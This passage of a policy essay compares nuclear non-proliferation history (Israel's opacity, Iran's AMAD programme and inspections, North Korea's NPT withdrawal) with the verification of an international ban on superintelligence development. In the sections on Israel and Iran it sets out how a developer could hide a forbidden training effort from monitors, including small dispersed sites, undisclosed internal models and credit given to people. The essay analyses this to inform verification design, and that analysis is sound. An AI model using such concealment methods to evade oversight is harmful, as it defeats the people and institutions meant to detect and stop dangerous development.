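Israel's arrangement required a programme that outsiders could not easily prove existed and a powerful government willing not to ask. An AI developer that wanted to escape a norm against superintelligence would need something similar. The physical side of a large training effort is at least as hard to hide as a reactor, because it needs a lot of electricity, many specialised chips, cooling equipment and big buildings.

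*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite imagery as usable by governments within a year to spot new data centres, chip factories and power infrastructure. Infrared images can show that a data centre is running, because its chips and cooling keep it within a narrow temperature range all day. A data centre also has many specialised parts besides its AI chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private records could reveal undeclared sites, as could news reports, social media posts and inspections.

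The number of places inspectors would have to check depends heavily on the minimum size they look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses estimates by Pilz and Heim, who put the number of data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide and consider this probably an undercount. Inspectors could work through a list of that length, and the largest training runs need far more than 10 megawatts. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. At that size, hospitals, hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges also draw power around the clock, so inspectors could mistake them for data centres if they looked only at electricity use.

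Some methods also work only once someone suspects a particular site. Sensors that pick up the vibration of cooling machinery or the electromagnetic emissions of computers can help confirm what a building contains, even underground, but are of little use for searching a whole country. It is also hard to tell an AI data centre from any other kind by satellite. A developer that spread its training over many small sites would be harder to find, and developers are getting better at training that way.

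People are in some respects harder to conceal than the equipment. In 1963 an American diplomat in Tel Aviv advised keeping "a fairly careful watch" on a dozen or so top Israeli scientists to detect a crash weapons programme. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had similarly inferred in 1942, from the fact that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, that the Americans were working on a bomb. Frontier AI researchers are also few, know one another well and often change employers.

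The parts of an AI project with no physical trace are harder to find. A better training method may be a few pages of text that a handful of people understand, and if it reduces the computing power needed for training, it also reduces the project's visible signs. A company can keep its test results private. It can also hide how it uses a finished model, because a data centre draws power and gives off heat whether it serves customers or runs the company's own research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. The research restriction would be much harder to check from outside.

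### Models that the public has not seen

AI companies already have models more capable than those they sell, and the clearest evidence came from OpenAI in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In August, it presented ten more results, which an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had produced before that model went on sale.

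On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a roughly 90-year-old question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The proof came from another internal model. In an account quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI refers to a "step change" in that model's performance and says the work took about 88 hours. Later that month OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, but didn't say which ones.

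In October the company released 722 manuscripts from an unnamed, unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. A day later it withdrew three of the papers because of an error in a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a computer-checkable version. On 26 October the company claimed to have solved part of a second famous problem, on the foundations of particle physics. Five outside physicists endorsed that claim on 10 November after examining the computer-checkable version, but the 1,147-page written proof was still private, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

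A correct proof is unusually good evidence of a hidden capability because outsiders can check it without seeing the model. It reveals much less about how the model works or how much help it had. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, although the independent panel of mathematicians that advised it had recommended publishing such details.

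OpenAI wanted the credit and announced its results within days or weeks, and developers ordinarily hold models back for testing before release, so none of this was an undeclared programme in the Israeli sense. But outsiders learned what the models could do only when OpenAI chose to tell them. A government would have less reason to disclose what its models could do. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises the US Congress on China, said he assumes China's best AI is "behind the curtain". If the US and Chinese governments both reason that way, each will discount whatever the other discloses.

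The Navier–Stokes affair also shows how secrets get out. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem with the help of AI models and made a breakthrough on 15 August. By 1 September OpenAI had heard rumours that prize problems had been solved, and it set its own model to work on them. Buckmaster says word of his research reached OpenAI before its first attempt. A competitor had heard something within about two and a half weeks, without satellites or inspectors. Rumours like these might expose a forbidden AI project, but they may come too late to rely on. Vanunu spoke out nearly twenty years after Israel had its first weapons.

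### An idle bomb and a working machine

An undeclared bomb can deter enemies while it sits in storage. In 1963 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's intelligence estimates, predicted that Israel would exploit the "psychological advantages" of a nuclear capability to keep its neighbours in check. For that, the neighbours only had to believe that the weapons existed. A superintelligence would be valuable for the work it did, such as designing weapons, breaking into networks or improving the next AI system. Its owner would have to run it to benefit from it, and the results would show up somewhere. On this argument, Israeli-style opacity would be a poor strategy for AI, because using the system would make it hard to hide.

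Once Israel had its weapons, rumours about them made it safer, but rumours of an unfinished superintelligence could also provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that such deterrence depends on states being able to monitor their rivals' progress. Nixon kept quiet about the weapons of a friend, which did not threaten the United States. China would have little reason to do the same for an American superintelligence bid, or the United States for a Chinese one. The developer's own government is more likely to help keep the secret, since it might prefer not to know what a favoured company was doing.

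But people may see a new drug, a better chip or a successful cyberattack without recognising that an AI system was behind it. OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write the paper about its Navier–Stokes result, and a developer that wanted to hide its system could let people take all the credit. If the system worked only on its own successor, there might be no results for outsiders to see.

Ordinary AI progress would also help conceal a forbidden system. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Astra, which OpenAI has released, produced new results on decades-old problems, and that Anthropic and Google have reported advances too. If permitted AI systems regularly surprise experts, another surprising result is only weak evidence that someone has built a forbidden one.

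Israel's opacity had to last for decades to be useful, but a secret bid for superintelligence would need to go unrecognised only until its owner was too far ahead to stop. A large enough advantage would eventually be hard to explain away, but inspectors who waited for suspicious results would probably be too late. They would need to see inside the companies, including what the models do before release, which is a kind of access the American visitors to Dimona never had.

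## Iran: weapons work that stayed ambiguous

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and has never left it. It secretly worked on nuclear weapons around the turn of the century, stopped before it had one, and later enriched uranium close to the level a weapon needs. No public evidence shows that it ever built a bomb. Israel built its arsenal outside the treaty while its main ally avoided asking about it. Iran had no such ally, and since June 2025 the United States and Israel have twice gone to war with Iran over its nuclear programme.

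### The AMAD plan

From 2002 the IAEA became increasingly concerned that organisations tied to Iran's military were doing undeclared nuclear work. It published its evidence in November 2011. In July 2015, Iran agreed a deal with six major powers to limit its nuclear programme, and also promised to help the agency settle these older questions by the end of the year. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) contains the agency's conclusions on twelve areas of suspected work.

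The agency traced the work to a physics research centre in the late 1980s. By the early 2000s it had come together in a project called the AMAD plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The twelve areas included management, purchasing, uranium supply, metal components, explosives, computer modelling, preparations for a test, and fitting a warhead to a missile. Iran denied that AMAD had existed, although it confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organisations involved.

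The agency was more certain about some areas than others. It concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating weapons-related work, and that Iranian scientists had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers. Iran had developed detonators and explosives technology that would be relevant to a bomb, but both also had other uses. The agency had learned nothing new about preparations for a nuclear test since 2011. Inspectors visited two workshops mentioned in documents about the missile project and found that they matched the documents' descriptions.

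According to the agency's information, Iran halted AMAD in late 2003 and cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces. Some activities continued after that without central coordination. Iran did some of the computer modelling before 2004 and the rest between 2005 and 2009, and the agency called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. It found no credible sign of weapons-related work after 2009. The agency judged overall that Iran's activities "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some relevant skills. USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* reproduces this judgement.

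One reason for this cautious wording is that the IAEA had found no credible sign that Iran diverted nuclear material to the weapons research. Member states had said that AMAD had kilograms of uranium metal available but never used it. The agency judged that such a quantity would fall within normal measurement uncertainty, so material accounting could not confirm or rule out that AMAD had it.

Iran also obstructed the agency at Parchin, a military complex where inspectors suspected it had installed a large chamber for explosives tests. The inspectors first asked to see the site in February 2012. Satellite images then showed that someone had covered the main building, replaced parts of its walls and roof, demolished five other structures and scraped away the ground around them. When the agency's director general went inside in September 2015, he saw no chamber. Iran maintained that the building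 had only stored chemicals for making explosives, but the agency's samples did not support this. The agency concluded that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

The governments that had negotiated the 2015 deal wanted the old questions closed so that they could carry out the deal. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reports that the IAEA's board adopted a resolution on the assessment that December. The board also closed its inquiry into the past work.

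### What the stolen archive added

In early 2018 Israeli agents took about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files from a secret archive in a warehouse outside Tehran. Israeli officials thought this was a fifth of the archive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the operation that April. In January 2019 six researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center went to Israel, where intelligence officials briefed them and showed them some of the documents.

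The plans were more definite than the IAEA had thought. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019), in *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, concluded that Iran had an approved and budgeted plan to make five nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test. At least one document indicated that the approval came from a committee of senior officials. Its members at the time included President Mohammad Khatami and Hassan Rouhani, who had become president by the time Iran agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal.

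Arnold and colleagues write that the IAEA's judgement about feasibility studies "was not correct". By the time of the halt, Iran appeared to have completed a weapon design and was preparing facilities to manufacture it. It was much further from having the enriched uranium it needed, because it had hardly any centrifuges running to enrich it.

The documents also cast doubt on how complete the 2003 halt was. The project's leaders stopped work at large sites that outsiders could identify but decided to continue research that would fill technical gaps. They planned to do some of it openly, with civilian explanations, and to hide the work that had no plausible one. *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, 2018) describes the same division, using archive documents from mid-2003.

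This evidence has serious limits. The Belfer group included no Farsi speakers and no experts in authenticating documents. Its members saw what Israeli officials chose to show them and could not rule out that other papers in the archive favoured Iran. Iran called the idea that it would leave such secrets in a warehouse "laughably absurd". The group was still convinced that the archive was real, because the documents were so detailed and matched public information so well.

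The papers mostly end in the mid-2000s, so they cannot establish what Iran did later. The day after Netanyahu's announcement, the IAEA (2018) only restated its 2015 findings. Arnold and colleagues also note that it remains unexplained why foreign intelligence services, which had penetrated the programme extensively, had not already learned all this.

### Did Iran break Article II?

Iran probably did not breach the treaty under Joyner's narrow reading of Article II, in which a breach requires physical construction. Iran drew up designs, ran computer models and tested explosives, but there is no public evidence that it made a weapon or the nuclear parts of one. The archive hardly changes this, since its budget for five bombs is only a plan. The IAEA had information that Iran also made simulated parts and mock-ups for a warhead, which are the hardest items to classify.

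If the archive is authentic, Iran almost certainly breached Article II on the broad reading, which follows Foster's test of purpose. An approved plan to make weapons is about the clearest evidence of purpose that outsiders could hope for. Given that plan, the explosives and modelling work is evidence of manufacture, even if the same technology has other uses. The State Department had accused Iran of violating Article II as early as 2005.

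The same disagreement applies to foreign help. In a later journal version of their study, Arnold and colleagues write that Iran had help from a number of foreign scientists and access to several foreign weapon designs. Article II also covers foreign help, but someone who reads it narrowly can argue that help with design is not yet help with manufacture.

The broad reading also leads to different conclusions in different years. Someone applying Foster's test with only the 2015 assessment could reasonably have hesitated, because so much of the technology had other uses. By 2018, the same work looked like a clear breach. The narrow reading is more predictable because it would have led to the same conclusion both times, but it would allow a government to approve an arsenal, design the warhead and prepare the factory without breaking its promise.

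No international body has chosen between these readings. In 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear activities, and in 2006 it referred the matter to the Security Council. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on the matter and ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. The case against Iran therefore concerned undeclared material and facilities much more than weapon designs.

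### Enrichment and the 2015 deal

The NPT allows peaceful enrichment under safeguards, but Iran hid its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002, and a second, inside a mountain at Fordow, until 2009. Other governments doubted that the purpose was peaceful, and Iran could not prove that it was. The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, made this dispute less important by limiting how much uranium Iran could hold and how far it could enrich it.

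Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors. It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and use about 5,000 centrifuges of an old type. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. American negotiators had sought limits that would extend Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon, to at least a year. They estimated that it was two or three months before the deal, and they expected the limits to preserve the longer margin for about ten years. Breakout time does not include the further time needed to make a weapon from the material.

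The deal also addressed the gap in Article II. Unlike the NPT, it listed several kinds of work that could contribute to designing a nuclear weapon, including computer modelling, and Iran promised not to do them.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran kept within them for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Most enrichment work comes at the lower levels, so 60 per cent is closer than it sounds to the roughly 90 per cent usually used in weapons. Iran never gave a convincing civilian reason for needing so much uranium enriched to that level.

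The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60), between ten and eleven times the 25 kilograms that the agency defines as a significant quantity.

### Time to the material and time to a weapon

Estimates of the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon fell from months to days. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran would need about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than one week.

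Estimates of how long Iran would need to build a weapon were much longer and varied more. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that Iran would need several months after it had the material. CNN reported in June 2025 that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was up to three years from being able to produce a weapon and deliver it to a target. When Netanyahu explained Israel's attack that month, he said Iran could have a weapon within a year, or perhaps a few months.

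Part of the difference arises because a crude device needs less work than a warhead that fits on a missile. The rest arises because analysts had to guess how much skill survived from AMAD, whereas they could calculate enrichment times from centrifuges and stocks that inspectors had seen. In political argument, people could easily mistake the week needed to produce the material for the time needed to build a bomb.

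All these estimates start from a decision to build a weapon, and American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had made that decision. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

### From a safeguards finding to a war

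On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The main grounds went back more than two decades, to the AMAD years. Iran had not credibly explained the traces of uranium that inspectors found at sites it had never declared, including a warehouse that Netanyahu named in September 2018. About two weeks before the vote, the agency had concluded that three of these sites belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

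That same day Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel's bombing campaign began that day. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

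UN sanctions returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 arrangements that Russia and China could not veto. Russia and China did not accept that the sanctions were legally back in force.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. WTOP reports that Trump said the aim was to prevent Iran from developing a nuclear weapon. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum of understanding in June. They talked again at the United Nations in September. Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026) describes an impasse since then, mainly over the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

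The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September (Xinhua). Al-Ahed News, an outlet aligned with Hezbollah, reports that 23 of the 35 members voted in favour and that Russia, China and Niger voted against (*Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*). This was the first such referral of Iran in twenty years. A referral would normally come before sanctions or force, but Iran had already faced both. At a Security Council meeting in October, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran to grant access immediately (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

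In its report of 13 November, the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the agency also acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" and suggested that inspectors return in stages. It did not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant or whether the plant contained nuclear material. That quarter it had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. A week after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

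### Leaving the treaty, or threatening to

Iranian lawmakers responded to the war by preparing to leave the NPT. One announced a fast-tracked bill on 28 March, though parliament had not met since the attacks began (Iran International, *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran*, 2026). The bill would withdraw Iran from the treaty, repeal the law implementing the 2015 nuclear deal, and support cooperation with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology. After the September referral, another lawmaker submitted a withdrawal bill and argued that membership brought "nothing but losses".

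On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the body of 88 clerics that appoints the supreme leader, joined the campaign. It called on officials to examine withdrawal from the NPT, review the defence doctrine and establish "the necessary deterrence capabilities", according to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. Eleven days later the chairman of parliament's security committee said that the bills were ready and that parliament would act as soon as the state decided to leave (TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

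Neither the clerics nor parliament can decide this alone. The Supreme National Security Council would decide, and the supreme leader would have the final say, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The council's head, Mohsen Rezaei, said in early November that it had not decided whether to change Iran's nuclear doctrine. Al-Ahed News reports that he restated the policy of not building weapons but described withdrawal as a possible response to threats. Iranian officials have long cited a religious ruling by Khamenei against nuclear weapons, which ABC Color's *Importante cuerpo político y religioso iraní pide revisión de la doctrina nuclear* (2026) dates to 2003. Khamenei is now dead, and more political and religious figures are openly calling for a bomb. Russia, which voted against the referral, does not want Iran to leave the treaty,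 according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

In early December 2026 Iran was still a party to the NPT and still denied wanting nuclear weapons. It had ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026). Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iranian diplomats in Vienna also claimed that inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose targets.

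The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) replies that nothing in the NPT makes inspections conditional on a political statement from the agency. That is correct, and Iran is still legally obliged to admit inspectors. But Iran's inspected plants have been attacked, so its worry about targeting is understandable, and a legal argument alone is unlikely to overcome it.

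A settlement was unlikely. Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement, and praised its naval blockade of Iranian ports as a way to pressure the government (CBS News' *Live Updates*). Three days later he said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, while Rezaei called Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable (CBS News).

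### The word "seek" at the 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT held their five-yearly review conference in New York from late April to 22 May 2026, a few weeks after the ceasefire. It ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said a very important reason was a paragraph of the final draft under which Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". He did not put the draft to the conference because he could see there was no consensus.

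According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted that the draft keep its reference to Iran. Iran refused to accept the reference and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning the attacks on Iranian facilities. Many other governments wanted the conference to express concern about Iran's violation of its safeguards agreement.

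The draft would have restricted Iran more than Article II restricts any state, because the article uses "seek" only for help to manufacture nuclear weapons. A ban on seeking the weapons themselves could cover even the earliest steps on Myrdal's ladder, such as discussions among politicians.

Iran had accepted nearly the same words in the preface to the 2015 deal, where it reaffirmed that it would never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. This suggests that the verb was not its main objection in 2026. NDTV quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association as saying that Iran objected to being singled out while the draft did not condemn the United States and Israel.

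Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that review conferences cannot ignore regional disputes but should not focus on them. The treaty remains in force without a final document. But the conference was the members' main chance to agree on a response to Iran's conduct and to the attacks on its plants, and they agreed on neither.

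### Two decades of delay, or a lesson in finishing

The case for the norm is that Iran had a plan for five weapons by 2003 and, as far as outsiders can tell, still had none in December 2026. Iran's membership of the treaty gave inspectors a right to ask questions and made secret plants a violation. It also gave other governments a shared reason to impose sanctions, and the sanctions eventually helped produce the 2015 deal. Iranian leaders kept denying that they wanted a bomb, even after they had enough uranium for several.

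The norm explains only part of this delay. Iran halted AMAD in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq, and fear of being next may have mattered more than any promise. Iran also had hardly any working centrifuges then, so it could not have produced the material for a weapon soon. Later, sabotage damaged its plants, and assassins killed several of its scientists, including Fakhrizadeh in 2020. The strongest evidence of restraint comes from after 2021, when Iran could have produced the material within months and later within days, yet American intelligence saw no decision to build a weapon. Even then, Iran may have held back because it expected to be attacked if it built one.

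Iranian supporters of withdrawal draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for parliament's security committee, says in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* that the treaty "has brought us no benefit" and did not protect Iran from nuclear-armed attackers. Israel, one of those attackers, never joined the treaty. North Korea left it and built a bomb, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites. A government comparing these cases might decide that being just short of a weapon is the most dangerous position, and that a state that gets that far should finish quickly and in secret.

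This argument leaves out much of Iran's own conduct. Iran hid facilities, failed to explain undeclared uranium and built up a stock of uranium with no convincing civilian use. Japan holds material for far more weapons and has not been attacked. Other governments could equally conclude that they should not come so close to a weapon without a clean inspection record and a powerful ally. Iran also met at least two of the political conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps linked to attacks on nuclear facilities, since it was highly autocratic and its foreign policy differed greatly from its attackers'. So far no other state has responded to the strikes by leaving the treaty.

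The record favours the case for the norm up to 2018 and its critics after that. While both sides kept to the 2015 deal, Iran had too little enriched uranium for a quick bomb, and inspectors knew where it was. The American and Israeli strikes destroyed plants that Iran would need years to replace. But at the end of 2026 the IAEA could not account for a stock of uranium large enough for about ten weapons, and Iranian politicians were openly debating whether to build a bomb, which their government had always denied wanting. The Security Council had not authorised the strikes, so it is hard to describe them as the treaty members enforcing their own rule.

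Enforcers of a norm against superintelligence bids would also struggle to prove purpose, and they would have much less time. Outsiders got their best evidence about AMAD by stealing it fifteen years after Iran halted the program, and experts still disagree about what that evidence proves. An AI developer could always say that it was training a larger model because customers wanted one, and that would often be true. By the time leaked plans proved otherwise, the bid might already have succeeded. A rule like the one in the 2015 deal may be more practical, because inspectors could object when Iran exceeded a limit on uranium without having to prove why. An AI agreement could similarly limit training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

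## North Korea: leaving the treaty and keeping the bomb

North Korea is the only state that has joined the NPT, announced its withdrawal and then built nuclear weapons. Inspectors found evidence of a breach in 1992, fourteen years before the country's first nuclear test. Other governments responded with talks, aid and sanctions but never with force, and by the end of 2026 North Korea had dozens of warheads.

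### Joining late and failing the first inspection

North Korea joined the treaty on 12 December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had offered it power reactors. A new member has 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. It objected to the American nuclear weapons in South Korea, which the United States withdrew in 1991. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that North Korea began operating a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, in 1986 and started building a plant to separate plutonium there around 1987. North Korea therefore built much of its plutonium programme as a treaty member, before regular inspections of the new plants began.

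The safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and North Korea submitted its first declaration on 4 May, reporting that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, which should have matched if both came from the same operation. They did not, and the agency's analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and not declared all of it. In a document circulated by the United Nations (1995), North Korea blamed the agency's calculations and said its scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank.

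The IAEA asked to visit two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, where samples might have settled the matter, but North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection under a provision of the safeguards agreement that, according to the International Peace Institute (2010), had not been used before. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April, and in May the Council called on North Korea to comply. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it.

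North Korea used Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause, to avoid an inspection, which led to direct talks with the United States. It then claimed that suspending its withdrawal gave it a special status, under which inspectors could maintain cameras and seals but not carry out full inspections. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994), it cited a message from the American negotiator Robert Gallucci as evidence that Washington had accepted this more limited standard. The IAEA had not accepted it, and reported in December 1993 that such inspections no longer gave any meaningful assurance that the declared plants were peaceful.

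### Why the United States did not attack in 1994

In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made in earlier years. The IAEA's board suspended most technical assistance on 10 June, and three days later North Korea left the agency. The United States prepared to seek UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. The Pentagon also planned a strike on Yongbyon.

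American planners were confident that they could destroy the plants. They were much more worried about North Korea's response, because it had many guns and rockets near the border, within range of Seoul. In *The Two Koreas*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer reports that President Clinton was given an estimate that May of 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first ninety days of a war, along with a very large number of civilian deaths. The planners expected to win, but South Korea's president opposed a strike that might start such a war.

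So North Korea could deter an attack with conventional weapons before it had a usable nuclear arsenal. This is one reason its programme survived when Iran's plants did not. Iran could not threaten an American ally with immediate damage on that scale. In June 1994, former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang and got Kim Il Sung, the country's leader, to agree to freeze the programme while North Korea and the United States negotiated.

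### The freeze and its collapse

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its reactors and its plutonium plant, eventually dismantle them, and remain in the NPT. In return, an international consortium would provide two power reactors of a different type by 2003, according to NTI. North Korea would also receive heavy fuel oil until the reactors were ready.

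The agreement allowed North Korea to delay full compliance with its safeguards agreement until the consortium had completed a significant part of the reactor project. In effect, North Korea received aid for promising to do what the treaty already required. But under the freeze, inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years and the reactor and the plutonium plant did not operate, which the treaty alone had not achieved.

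The rest of the bargain fell behind schedule. The consortium did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. The IAEA estimated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's 1992 declaration, but 17 rounds of technical talks produced no progress on the main questions.

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea denied it. The consortium suspended fuel oil shipments, and North Korea announced on 12 December that it was ending the freeze. It began cutting seals and disabling cameras ten days later and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 8 January 2003, RFE/RL (2003) looked back at the 1993 crisis and suggested that diplomacy might work again. Two days later North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT.

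In *Hinge Points* (2023), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, argues that the United States was wrong to give up a working freeze on plutonium because of an enrichment effort that was much further from producing a bomb. Defenders of the decision reply that North Korea was cheating and that continued fuel shipments would have rewarded it. Hecker's criticism is persuasive even if they are right about the cheating, because ending the deal gave North Korea its plutonium back and did nothing to stop the enrichment.

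North Korea soon extracted plutonium from the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. Inspectors from the IAEA had watched that fuel in storage throughout the freeze, but the agency had no way to keep it there once North Korea expelled them. Outside estimates of the plutonium extracted are typically 20 to 30 kilograms, which is between two and four of the IAEA's significant quantities.

The Security Council first responded to the withdrawal on 9 April 2003, by expressing "concern". China hosted talks among six governments, and in September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The talks then led North Korea to shut down Yongbyon a second time, which inspectors confirmed in July 2007, but it ended cooperation in April 2009 and tested again the next month. Its sixth and most powerful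 test was in September 2017.

### Has North Korea legally left?

Governments still dispute whether North Korea's withdrawal in January 2003 was valid. North Korea said the withdrawal took effect after one day, because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended that notice one day before the three-month notice period ended.

Article X does not provide for suspending a notice, and even in 1993 the parties disagreed about what the suspension meant. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, wrote at the time that Western governments considered North Korea still a member, while North Korea claimed it had left but was delaying the effect of its departure to allow talks. If the suspension cancelled the first notice, North Korea needed to give a new one in 2003 and wait another three months. If the January announcement counted as that new notice, the withdrawal took effect in April 2003, so the objection concerns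 the date more than the result.

A more serious objection is that North Korea's reasons for withdrawing may not have qualified under Article X. In 1993 it cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and what it called the IAEA's bias. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries, questioned whether these were the extraordinary events that the article requires. But the article leaves that judgement to the withdrawing state and gives nobody the power to overrule it.

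Some lawyers also argue that a state should not be able to escape responsibility for a breach by leaving the treaty. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before its withdrawal. It also encouraged suppliers to insist on a right to recover exported nuclear equipment if the buyer left. Neither measure makes withdrawal unlawful, and suppliers could have recovered little from North Korea, which had built the Yongbyon reactor itself.

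According to the IAEA's fact sheet, the NPT's parties, its depositaries and the Security Council have issued no agreed statement on North Korea's membership. The agency cannot decide the matter because it is not a party to the treaty. At a meeting of the parties in 2003, the chairman held North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to decide whether to display it.

Governments have practical reasons to leave open whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT. Declaring that it had left would seem to accept its departure, but if they declared that it was still a member, its delegates could claim a seat and block agreement at conferences that work by consensus. Since 2006 the legal demand that North Korea disarm has rested on Security Council resolutions, which apply whether or not it is a party.

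### What sanctions did, and who stopped watching them

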